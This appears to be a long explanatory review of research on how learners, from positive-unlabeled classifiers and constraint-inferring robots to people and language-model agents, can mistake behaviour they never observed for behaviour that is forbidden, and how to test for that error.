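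*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) shows that the likelihood depends only on the product of the labeling rate and the probability of being positive, so the likelihood alone can't determine a separate labeling rate for each kind of customer. A score of 0.01 could equally mean a 50% chance of liking the film and a 2% chance of rating it, or a 2% chance of liking it and a 50% chance of rating it. One remedy, SARPU, lets the labeling rate depend on only some of the features that predict the class. Another, *PUe* (2026), gives more weight to labeled examples of kinds that rarely get labels, though it also shows that the estimated labeling rates behind these weights can't be completely unbiased.

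Neither remedy helps if the labeling rate is zero. If a rule keeps robots out of a passable corridor, the corridor's score and labeling rate are both 0, so the correction divides 0 by 0, which is undefined. This is the same failure of positivity that leaves the effect of an untried action unknown. A planner that uses the hospital's overall labeling rate of 0.2 would get no warning, because 0 divided by 0.2 is 0, and would treat the corridor as impassable.

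Dividing every score by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so the correction can improve the level of the probabilities but not how well they rank positive examples above negative ones.

### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

Demonstrations raise the same problem for a robot that has to learn where it must not go. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers the constraints an expert obeys from records of the expert's behavior. A constraint might be a wall, a rule or a preference, such as keeping further from glass than from metal. The method usually assumes that the learner already knows the reward, such as reaching a goal by the shortest path.

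Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. In their model, an expert usually chooses high-reward paths but sometimes chooses worse ones. For a path τ with reward R(τ) and a set of constraints C,

P(τ | C) = e<sup>R(τ)</sup> / (sum of e<sup>R</sup> over all paths that C allows)

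A path that breaks a constraint has probability zero. Forbidding a path that the expert never took removes its term from the normalizing sum, which makes the demonstrations more likely. The method starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises that likelihood most.

This works well if the expert passes up a clearly better option. Suppose a direct route has a reward of −1 and a detour has −3. An expert free to use both would take the detour 12% of the time. If the log contains five trips, all by the detour, it is about 42,000 times more likely if the direct route is forbidden than if both routes are allowed.

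But forbidding the other route also raises the likelihood when the expert simply had no reason to use it. With two equally good routes and one recorded trip, forbidding the unused route doubles the likelihood. A Bayesian who began with a 1% probability that the route was forbidden would raise it only to about 2%. Maximum likelihood has no such starting probability, so unless something stops it, it keeps adding constraints until it has forbidden everything the expert didn't do.

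*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process on a grid. The learner first plans a direct path to the goal. The expert went another way, so the learner marks part of its own path as forbidden and plans again. It repeats this until its path matches the expert's.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example of the resulting mistake. Two simulated experts crossed a grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, and both avoided water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden only because neither expert had visited them.

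### Peng and Billard's method

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, first applied the correction for missing labels to this problem. States in the demonstrations are positive, meaning allowed. A policy trained to maximise reward supplies the unlabeled states, some allowed and some forbidden. A classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the method then lowers the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c.

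The random-labeling assumption requires the expert and the policy to visit allowed states in similar proportions. Suppose the policy cuts through a lobby on its way to a forbidden corridor, while the expert uses the main hallway. The lobby is allowed, but it appears only in the unlabeled data, so the classifier is likely to label it forbidden.

For this reason, Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, dropped the assumption. Their second method repeats five steps:

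1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the constraints inferred so far.
2. Keep only its paths that earn more than the expert's path from the same starting point. These presumably break a constraint somewhere.
3. Measure how far each state on these paths is from the nearest demonstrated states, and mark those beyond a chosen distance as forbidden. Then add the state on each path that is closest to the marked ones, to bring the boundary nearer to the real one.
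4. Train a classifier to separate the demonstrated states from the marked ones.
5. Save the marked states for later rounds, so that the classifier doesn't forget them once the policy avoids them.

The distance in step 3 serves the same purpose as c. If it is zero, nearly every state that the expert didn't visit counts as forbidden. If it is too large, the method misses real constraints. Peng and Billard say the distance reflects the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. For a simulated running robot, they set it by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

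The method was tested on four simulated tasks against the approach in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends maximum-likelihood inference to neural networks. In one task, a robot arm had to learn a hidden speed limit from 30 demonstrations. The new method broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the older one.

In another task, the arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders, and the method had ten demonstrations. Peng and Billard compared two kinds of policy, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that steers around the inferred region by a fixed formula:

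| Measure | Trained policy | Steering formula |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the forbidden region that the method found | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Share of the inferred region that was really forbidden | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps that broke the real constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

The robot was very safe, but more than half of the region it avoided was allowed. With the steering formula, the inferred forbidden region was more than twice as large as the real one. The safety figure doesn't measure this unnecessary avoidance, because a robot that avoids all unfamiliar space also breaks few constraints. This matters little for an arm with plenty of room around the cylinders, but a hospital robot might lose its only route to a ward.

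### Learning constraints without unsafe data

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a learned world model to create the missing negative examples. The method changes an expert's actions at random and uses the model to predict the next 24 steps. If the changed sequence would earn more reward than the expert's, including the estimated reward after those steps, the method treats it as forbidden.

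They prove that this is correct under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert does as well as the constraints allow, and the predictions and estimated rewards are exact. If a better sequence broke no constraint, the expert could have used it and done better, which contradicts the assumption. So the sequence must break a constraint at some point.

This reasoning doesn't apply to sequences that would earn less than the expert's, so it doesn't treat everything the expert avoided as forbidden. But it works only if the expert considered every option. If a hospital's software has never evaluated a certain corridor, a faster route through it looks forbidden even though no rule or wall blocks it.

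In five simulated walking and running tasks, 92% to 100% of the selected sequences broke a constraint. However, the proof doesn't establish which step broke it. In the worst task, a quarter of the states in these sequences were allowed, yet training raises the average constraint score of the whole sequence.

The expert's own path is a second source of evidence. If going faster would earn more reward but the expert always stays at the same speed, there is probably a speed limit close to that speed. Zhang and colleagues express this with the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, equations that describe how reward and constraints balance at an optimum. They penalise the network when the expert's choices don't satisfy these conditions under the constraints it has learned.

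To find out what each source contributes, they measured how many transitions in a separate dataset of safe and unsafe behavior the learned constraint would allow:

| Task | Really allowed | Synthetic violations only | Expert's optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant robot, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
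| Cheetah robot, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With synthetic violations alone, the network rejected everything. It still ranked allowed states above forbidden ones best, with an average AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.749 for both sources together and 0.564 for optimality alone, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The cheetah robot trained with the constraint learned from synthetic violations alone broke no rules but earned a reward of −3, compared with 2,338 when the network used both sources. The combined method was still too restrictive in all five tasks.

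Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from both expert and possibly unsafe behavior. The new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%, although it learned its constraints from the expert data alone. (To train the final policies, the researchers used the mixed data for every method.)

Across four mazes, the inferred and real forbidden regions overlapped by an average of 0.71 of their combined area for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. The researchers marked the 15% of each maze with the highest scores as forbidden, so the result shows that the new method ranks locations better, but not that it can estimate how much of a maze is forbidden.

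### Missing facts in knowledge graphs

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples, such as (Mozart, occupation, composer). Models that predict missing facts learn to give recorded triples high scores and false ones low scores. Since most graphs contain few or no false triples, developers usually create them by replacing one part of a true triple at random. This is fairly safe for a country's capital. It isn't safe for a company's employees, because the replacement may be a real employee whom the graph doesn't list. Such a triple is a *false negative*, and training on it teaches the model to reject a true fact.

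Moon (2026), in *How Many and How Much?*, written with Yunyong Ko, estimates this risk by assuming that every true fact has the same chance ε of being in the graph, just as c is constant in the correction for missing labels. If a graph with E entities records d employees for a company, the company should have about d/ε in total. The share of unrecorded candidates who really work there is then

(d/ε − d) / (E − d)

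With 10,000 entities and an ε of 50%, a company with 100 recorded employees should have another 100 unrecorded ones, about 1% of the 9,900 remaining candidates. A training method that draws 256 random negatives for each recorded employee would wrongly treat two or three real employees as negatives each time, on average. For a company with one recorded employee, the risk is about a hundred times lower.

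The method, RADAR, therefore draws fewer negatives where the graph already records many answers. It doesn't need the value of ε, because a constant ε affects every estimate in the same way and leaves their order almost unchanged. But if the graph has complete staff lists for large companies and only scattered mentions of small ones, a long list is a sign of completeness, and RADAR draws fewer negatives where they are more likely to be correct.

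In tests, RADAR drew over 90% fewer false negatives than methods with a fixed number of negatives. Part of this reduction comes from drawing fewer negatives overall, and the tests could count only false negatives that appeared in held-out data. Moon and Ko measured accuracy by *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages scores of 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and so on. Going back to a fixed number of negatives lowered this average by 4.5% on average. Removing a separate technique, which gives more weight to negatives that are hard for the model to reject, lowered it by 11%.

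Another remedy is to add statements that are explicitly false. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (Sousa and Paulheim, 2025) trains one model on positive statements and another on negative ones. After an initial phase, each model learns from false examples that the other scores as most plausible. On data from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 4.7% to 10.1% for one type of model and from 6.9% to 9.6% for another. A third type improved only from 10.1% to 10.4%.

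However, the negative statements for Wikidata are also inferred from absence. The method that produced them finds facts recorded for most similar people but missing for one person, and treats the missing fact as false. In the paper's example, Wikidata lists several US presidents as lawyers but not Barack Obama, so the method infers that he was not one, although he practised law in Chicago for years. The improved scores don't show that the negative statements are true, because the test only measured how well the models ranked positive ones.

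The researchers had better evidence for the negative statements in their second dataset, which describes what proteins do. Those statements come from evolutionary trees that indicate when a family of proteins lost a function. Adding them improved one model's predictions of which proteins interact, raising its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 58.5% to 67.3%. For another type of model, training on the negative statements alone worked slightly better on most measures than training on positive and negative statements together.

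Logical rules can supply negatives that are certainly false. If a knowledge base includes the facts that ham is a meat and that nothing is both a meat and a vegetable, then "ham is a vegetable" contradicts it. "Ham is spicy" is undetermined if no rule or fact settles it. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) argue in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* that training on random negatives pushes both kinds of statement towards the same low scores, although undetermined statements include the new facts that knowledge base completion models are supposed to find.

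Seven models were tested on a small knowledge base about pizza. For simple statements of the form "every X is a Y", the models scored a contradiction at least as high as an undetermined statement in 45% to 73% of pairs. Guessing would give about 50%. The model with the best mean reciprocal rank did so in 61% of pairs, so ranking true statements well is poor evidence that a model can recognise impossible ones.

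Mashkova and Hoehndorf then trained three of the models only on contradictions instead of random negatives. This reduced ordering errors in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, by up to 13 percentage points, but lowered ranking accuracy in half of them. In most combinations, the models still misordered more than 43% of sets containing one contradiction, one undetermined statement and one that follows from the knowledge base. The approach also needs rules about which categories exclude each other. GALEN, a large medical knowledge base, has no such rules, so it provides no contradictions of this kind to learn from.

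## Do learners take behaviour nobody shows for behaviour that is forbidden?

Someone learning a community's rules has to consider why people don't do something. People leave most possible acts undone because they see no point in them, so a learner that treats all of these acts as forbidden will infer far too many rules. A robot that infers constraints from demonstrations can often ignore why the expert avoided a place, because a wall and a rule have the same effect on the recorded path.

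### Unusual, disapproved of or prohibited

"Nobody does it", "people disapprove of it" and "a rule prohibits it" can each be true without the others. Nobody walks backwards through a hospital, although no rule prohibits it and few people would mind. Many visitors make loud phone calls in the waiting room, and others disapprove, but there may be no rule against it. A sign may prohibit phones on a ward where everyone uses them and nobody objects.

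Psychologists call a regularity in what people do a *descriptive norm*, and a shared standard for what they should or shouldn't do an *injunctive norm*. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, note that people can learn descriptive norms directly by watching. How they infer injunctive norms from descriptive ones is a separate question, and in making that inference they can mistake behaviour nobody shows for behaviour that is forbidden.

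### Twenty people and a lawn

Suppose twenty people walk round a lawn and none crosses it. Before seeing them, an observer thought there was a 10% chance of a ban. If everyone obeys a ban, the Bayesian calculation used earlier for the corridor gives these results:

| Chance that each person would cross if allowed | Chance that none of the twenty crosses if allowed | Probability of a ban |
|---|---|---|
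| 30% | 0.08% | 99% |
| 10% | 12% | 48% |
| 1% | 82% | 12% |

If crossing the lawn is allowed, a 30% chance that each person crosses is plausible when it lies between a station and an office, and 1% when there is nothing on the other side. In both cases, the observer sees everyone walk round. About 710 people with no reason to cross would have to walk round to give as much evidence of a ban as twenty people with a good reason to cross. To judge whether crossing is forbidden, a learner therefore has to know what people want as well as what they do.

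The calculation also assumes that the twenty people decide independently. If nineteen of them follow the first, there is only one independent decision, and the probability of a ban rises from 10% to just 14%, even on the lawn by the station.

Disapproval can also keep people from crossing, which makes a ban harder to infer. Suppose the observer initially assigns a 10% probability to a ban, 10% to there being no ban but enough disapproval to keep everyone off, and 80% to neither. After twenty people with a good reason to cross have walked round, a ban and mere disapproval are each about 50% likely. Watching more people walk round would not help the observer tell which it is, because people would do so in either case.

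### What people assume about acts that no rule mentions

Someone who knows some of the rules still has to decide what to assume about acts those rules don't mention. A default for such acts is called a *closure principle*. One is *natural liberty*, under which whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Another is *residual prohibition*, under which whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Both are closed-world assumptions, the first that the list of prohibitions is complete and the second that the list of permissions is.

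In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) report that people who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, the principle that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. People who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, the principle that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. The evidence for residual prohibition was weaker at first. In two early studies, with 114 and 49 participants, the answers of people taught permissions did not differ significantly from chance, while the answers of people taught prohibitions differed from chance by about half a standard deviation in both studies.

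A later study, with 93 participants, found a much larger effect. Its test statistics imply that people taught permissions and people taught prohibitions differed by about 2.8 standard deviations. Those taught a mixture differed from the permission group by about 1.7 standard deviations but from the prohibition group by only 0.5, so they leaned towards assuming that unmentioned acts are allowed. Nichols and Gaus found the same tendency in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), but it was weaker when the unmentioned act could cause harm.

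Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the basic experiment with 80 adults and tested obligations on another 40. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that contains only two rules, about the red barn and the yellow barn. They then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, on scales from 1 to 6:

| The two rules | Visiting the green barn is permissible | It is forbidden | It is obligatory |
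|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Mice must visit | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The gap between 1.9 and 5.7 is about three standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. After learning obligations, people were less sure. Stegall and colleagues interpret these answers as natural liberty, but the average permissibility rating was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5.

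These inferences make sense if the person who wrote the rules was knowledgeable and trying to be helpful. A helpful rule-writer listing the barns that mice may visit would include the green one if it were allowed, so its absence suggests a ban. If the list is of forbidden barns, its absence suggests that it is allowed. Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained their answers by saying that a rule would have mentioned the green barn if it were off limits.

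Young children are stricter than adults. Stegall and colleagues told simpler versions of the story to 103 children aged four to six. Of the 33 who heard that mice *have to* go into two barns, 23 thought the green barn was not okay, whereas adults tended to think it was. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which tested 115 adults and 120 children, found that children taught prohibitions also made restrictive judgements about other acts until the age of five.

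Participants in these experiments learned stated rules and never watched anyone act, so the results don't show people mistaking unseen behaviour for forbidden behaviour, but they suggest how the mistake could arise. A record of what people do looks like a list of permitted acts, and someone who thinks the list is complete will apply residual prohibition and treat everything else as forbidden. That would be reasonable if a teacher had chosen the examples to show everything that is allowed, but nobody chooses the events in a robot log or a year of video for that purpose.

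Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty is the better default for a changing society because it leaves people free to explore new circumstances. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, a philosophical reply, rejects Gaus's defence of this default, contending that his main thought experiment shows only the trivial point that there is a presumption in favour of a moral concern when it is the only relevant one. People readily infer liberty, but that doesn't show they are right to.

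An AI system can use different defaults for different acts. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) recommends treating sensitive acts, such as sharing certain user information, as forbidden unless someone permits them, and simple acts, such as walking or sitting, as permitted unless someone forbids them. This fits the finding that people are less inclined to assume an act is permitted when it could cause harm. As with pessimism in planning, a system can refuse an act by default without concluding that a rule forbids it.

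### A learner that infers norms from behaviour

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that makes the lawn inference for many possible norms at once. It operates in a simulated world where agents collect apples, a river gradually fills with dirt and some land belongs to particular agents. Three experienced agents follow five norms, two prohibitions and three obligations. The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms and isn't told which ones the agents follow.

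For each candidate norm, the learner predicts what the other agents would probably do if they pursued their own rewards while following that norm. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in the norm according to how well the prediction fits their actual behaviour.

When an agent walks past ripe apples on someone else's land, the learner treats a ban on taking them as more likely, because the agent would otherwise have had a reason to take them. The same walk is much weaker evidence if there are no apples. The learner therefore takes motive into account, as the lawn example requires. It adopts a norm when the norm's probability reaches 95%.

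It found most of the real norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits from rewards and punishments needed millions. But it also adopted many norms that the experienced agents did not have. *Recall* is the share of real norms that the learner found, and *precision* is the share of its adopted norms that were real:

| Steps observed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
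| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had typically found about four of the five real norms and adopted roughly nine false ones. More observation improved recall but lowered precision. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final precision was 6%.

Some of the false norms are clear cases of the mistake. For example, the learner wrongly concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody had the chance to move when it was. Oldenburg and Tan call such norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

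Other false norms were near-duplicates, such as rules that differ only in whether they apply above 30% or 40% dirt. The learner updates its belief in each norm as if no other norm existed, which keeps the calculation manageable. But once one rule explains the behaviour, the learner can't lower its belief in overlapping rules that are no longer needed. Oldenburg and Tan don't report how many false norms had each cause, so the low precision doesn't measure how often the learner mistook unseen behaviour for forbidden behaviour.

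The learner also made the opposite error. One norm required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, but a farmer had to catch up with the cleaner to do so and often failed. The learner tended to treat these failed attempts as a sign that there was no obligation, so its average confidence in the norm was only 40% after 300 steps.

Learners can also create a norm by wrongly believing that it already exists. In another experiment, three learners started with no shared norms, watched each other and tried out norms that they thought might hold. Without any punishment, they came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. If one learner avoids an act because it wrongly believes the act is banned, the others count this as evidence for the ban. They then avoid the act too, which confirms the first learner's belief.

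### Language models in unfamiliar communities

It is hard to test whether a language model can learn norms from behaviour, because the model may already have learned them from its training text. Two studies from late 2026 therefore used arbitrary norms that no model could have learned beforehand.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with 5 to 9 other agents. One of 50 hidden norms applies, such as a ban on entering a marked zone or a required shape for the queue. Agents are always physically able to break the norm, but any agent that does so is marked with a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. It must then reach two goals in new episodes, where the shortest path always breaks the norm.

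Claude Opus 5 reached both goals without a violation in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of episodes when the researchers told it the norm, so the tasks themselves were not the main difficulty. Human players reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but doesn't measure how well they usually do.

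The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. While it held this belief, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model revised the belief only after receiving a penalty itself.

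The supposedly forbidden behaviour was shown in this example, and because every violation in NormGym draws a red cross, one unpunished move was enough to refute the belief. This false prohibition is therefore related to the mistake of taking unseen behaviour for forbidden behaviour, but isn't a case of it. It suggests that watching more behaviour may not correct a false prohibition, even when the behaviour contradicts it.

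In a test closer to this question, the researchers took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model never named the habit as the norm, and its success stayed at 100% for six of the eight. So it didn't assume that something everyone does must be required. However, these were the easiest norms for it, and the red crosses pointed to the real norm.

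*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) got a different result when sanctions were less informative. A newcomer joins two other language models that discuss difficult exam questions. The two models share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows one of 48 hidden norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response", without explanation. A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions rarely followed the norm, so the researchers added a second model that tried to work out the norm and edit the newcomer's messages.

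When the other agents were also given personal habits that had no effect on who could join in, the editing models copied these habits along with the norm, in many cases more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the model's description of it also required another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

Copying everything can be a sensible way to gain acceptance if it has no downside. To give it one, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and added habits such as writing a sonnet before the answer. The models did not become more selective, and both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly all versions. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before, both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

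A duty to do something is the same as a ban on leaving it out, so a model that treats a habit as compulsory has invented a prohibition. But this case, too, only resembles mistaking unobserved behaviour for forbidden behaviour. The habits belonged to individual agents, so the models had access to messages that lacked them and still got a normal response. The models failed to use that evidence, whereas the lawn example provides none.

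The results may differ because a red cross marks a particular move, while "No response" could refer to any part of a message. Versions that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied fewer habits, which supports this explanation. However, the two studies also used different models and tasks.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Models also have to rely on norms they learned from text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations each, and the models estimated each society's average rating.

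The models' estimates varied across societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey responses did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better for kissing and flirting than for ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. Prompting in local languages reduced the problem but did not remove it.

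A model that makes societies look too similar will underestimate how acceptable some behaviours are in some places and overestimate it in others, so this finding is not evidence that models take unobserved behaviour for forbidden behaviour. On average, the models did rate behaviour as slightly less appropriate than people did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point range, but the study does not link this to behaviour missing from their training data. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it but fail to express it as accurate numbers.

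### What sanctions and permissions add

Compliant behaviour is weak evidence of a rule when people have no reason to break it. A single reaction to someone who does the act can be much stronger evidence. Suppose there is no point in crossing the lawn, so that after twenty walkers stay off it the probability of a ban is only 12%. A toddler who knows nothing of any rule then runs across it. If bystanders would object half the time under a ban and 1% of the time otherwise, an objection raises the probability of a ban to 87%, and silence lowers it to 6%.

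People treat sanctions as evidence that a norm exists. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, but more likely again if a witness then asked the person to put things right. For litter, the predictions of a model in which both norms and desires influence behaviour had a correlation of 0.93 with participants' answers, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. For trays, desires alone did as well as the full model, at 0.94. Tan and Ong suggest that littering gave a clearer result because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want.

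Learners can't infer a rule from sanctions if everyone obeys it, which is why NormGym always includes at least one agent that breaks the norm. A frown shows disapproval but not necessarily a prohibition, while a fine from a park warden shows that a rule exists and that someone enforces it. A lack of objection is evidence that an act is allowed only if someone who would have objected saw it.

An explicit permission shows that something is allowed without depending on anyone's motives or on anyone breaking a rule. If the park's owner puts up a sign saying that visitors may walk on the lawn, visitors can tell that it's allowed even if nobody ever does it. But they could wrongly conclude that the lawn next to it, which has no sign, is closed. People who learned that mice may visit the red and yellow barns made the same kind of inference and concluded that the green barn was forbidden. To prevent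 this, the owner also has to state the default, for example that all lawns are open unless a sign closes them.

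## How can one test a model for the mistake?

A test of whether a model treats unseen events as impossible must include both impossible events and possible events that are just as unfamiliar. If it included only impossible events, a model that rejects everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

Suppose a tester assembles 400 events that are all missing from the training data, half of them possible and half impossible. The tester adds 200 possible events that appear in the data often, then asks the model whether each event could happen:

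| Events | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen and impossible | 190 | 10 |
| Unseen and possible | 150 | 50 |
| Familiar and possible | 4 | 196 |

The model rejects 95% of the impossible events, but it also rejects 75% of the unseen events that are possible. Of the 340 unseen events it rejects, 190 are impossible, so a rejection raises the probability that an event is impossible only from 50% to 56%. If 90% of unseen events in the real world are possible, only 12% of the unseen events it rejects will be impossible.

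The familiar events are a control. The model rejects only 2% of them, so it doesn't reject events indiscriminately. If it had also rejected 75% of the familiar events, absence from the data could not explain the rejections.

These counts depend on the model's threshold for accepting an event. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, doesn't, but the tester needs the model's scores to calculate it. The counts for the unseen events are consistent with any AUROC from 0.24 to 0.96. At 0.96, moving the threshold will remove most of the false rejections, but at 0.6, no threshold will separate the two groups well.

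Checking calibration can also expose the problem. Suppose the model gives each event it rejects a 5% chance of being possible, but 44% of the rejected unseen events in the test are possible. The model is then far too confident that these events are impossible. However, this result depends on the tester's choice to use equal numbers of possible and impossible unseen events. If only 5% of unseen events in the real world were possible, about 4% of the rejected ones would be, and the same answers would be well calibrated. Testers therefore have to reweight the results to match the mix expected in use.

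The possible and impossible events should also match in topic, length and word frequency, as in the better sentence-pair tests. Using 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly if the sentences are not paired, because it also depends on what they mean. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds a control for rarity by comparing 50 common grammatical sentences with 50 rarer grammatical ones, as well as with ungrammatical and odd ones. This comparison can show whether an error lowers a sentence's probability more than rarity does.

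### Knowing that an event is unseen and possible

In an artificial world, the researcher writes the rules and generates the data, so they know what is possible and what the model saw. This let LeBrun and colleagues compare a model's probabilities with the true ones. But the results depend on how the researcher builds the world. In their experiments, models underestimated the probability of new sentences more when the artificial language was more predictable, and nobody knows which setting best represents English.

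Simulators offer a similar check for world models. In *Two Actions from One State*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) return a simulator to a state from the log and run both the logged action and a different one. The new outcome is known to be possible because the simulator produced it. On three visual control tasks, a model trained only on logged behaviour was no better than a constant guess at predicting how a change of action would change the outcome. But this method supplies only possible events, and nobody can return a real hospital to exactly the same state.

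Another approach is to train a model on records up to a certain date and test it on later events, such as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A researcher can also remove known events from the training data, as Leong and Linzen did with passive sentences. Later events show what is possible, but the test's impossible cases must come from another source, because an event that still hasn't happened may happen next year. The training data can also leak information about a later event, for example if they include plans for it. And the world can change, so a corridor that robots use this year may have had a wall across it last year.

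If a model was trained on natural text and the developer has published that text, testers can search it for each event. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations. A search that also counts similar descriptions will eventually find a match for almost anything. Neither search shows that an unseen event is possible, so people have to judge that. In *Shades of Zero*, people often disagreed with the researchers about improbable events.

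### Checking what a log covers

A tester who works with logged actions needs to know which actions the log covers in which situations. Testers usually check this by estimating the probability of each action from the details of the situation, then counting how many estimates are close to 0 or 1.

Another check is the *effective sample size*, which shows how much information is left when a few records carry most of the weight. For weights w,

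effective sample size = (Σw)<sup>2</sup> / Σw<sup>2</sup>

If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the 100 records are worth only about 8.5 equally weighted ones.

Both checks can raise false alarms when the descriptions are very detailed. Suppose staff toss a coin to send each robot by the lift or the ramp, so each route has a 50% chance in every situation. If the log describes each trip by five yes-or-no details, 10,000 trips spread over 32 situations, with about 300 trips in each and plenty by both routes. With twenty details, there are over a million possible situations, and only about 1% of trips share their situation with another trip. Nearly every situation in the log then has only one trip, so the route not taken appears to have no chance.

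Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, studied this effect in medical records. Doctors' notes can reveal reasons for a treatment that the structured data leave out, but many of their words have nothing to do with the choice. For intensive-care patients with sepsis, Zhang and Cai counted how many estimated treatment probabilities fell below 3% or above 97%:

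| Description of the patient | Estimates below 3% or above 97% | Effective sample size, as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 8% | 21% |
| Notes | 26% | 20% |
| Both | 24% | 22% |
| Both, using only selected words from the notes | 0% | 83% |

The method favours words that help predict the treatment and the outcome, and it penalises using many words. It adds another penalty if the unexplained parts of the treatment and outcome are still related, which suggests that the selected words miss a common cause.

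However, better overlap doesn't show that a description is adequate. If an analyst ignored whether a colleague was there to hold the lift door, the log would seem to cover the lift better, but it would still contain no trips by robots alone. In Zhang and Cai's tests with known answers, a rival method, DIVA, left only 1.5% of estimates outside the range, compared with 10.7% for theirs. But with the same type of estimator, DIVA's 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 90% for theirs. Selecting words also increased the bias when the whole note influenced both treatment and outcome.

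Relying only on a fitted model of outcomes is worse, because its output doesn't show when it is extrapolating. In the same tests, 95% intervals from these models contained the right answer in only 8% to 21% of runs. It is therefore better to check the data's coverage at several levels of detail, keeping the details that plausibly affect both the choice and the outcome. A gap that remains in the coarsest description that keeps those details is more likely to be real.

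### Measuring very small probabilities

Testers can easily calculate the probability a language model gives to one exact sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But countless sentences can describe a robot entering a corridor, so testers usually generate many outputs and count how often the event occurs. If its probability is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 outputs will contain no examples. A model that had ruled the event out would also produce no examples. By the rule of three, finding none in 10,000 outputs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true probability.

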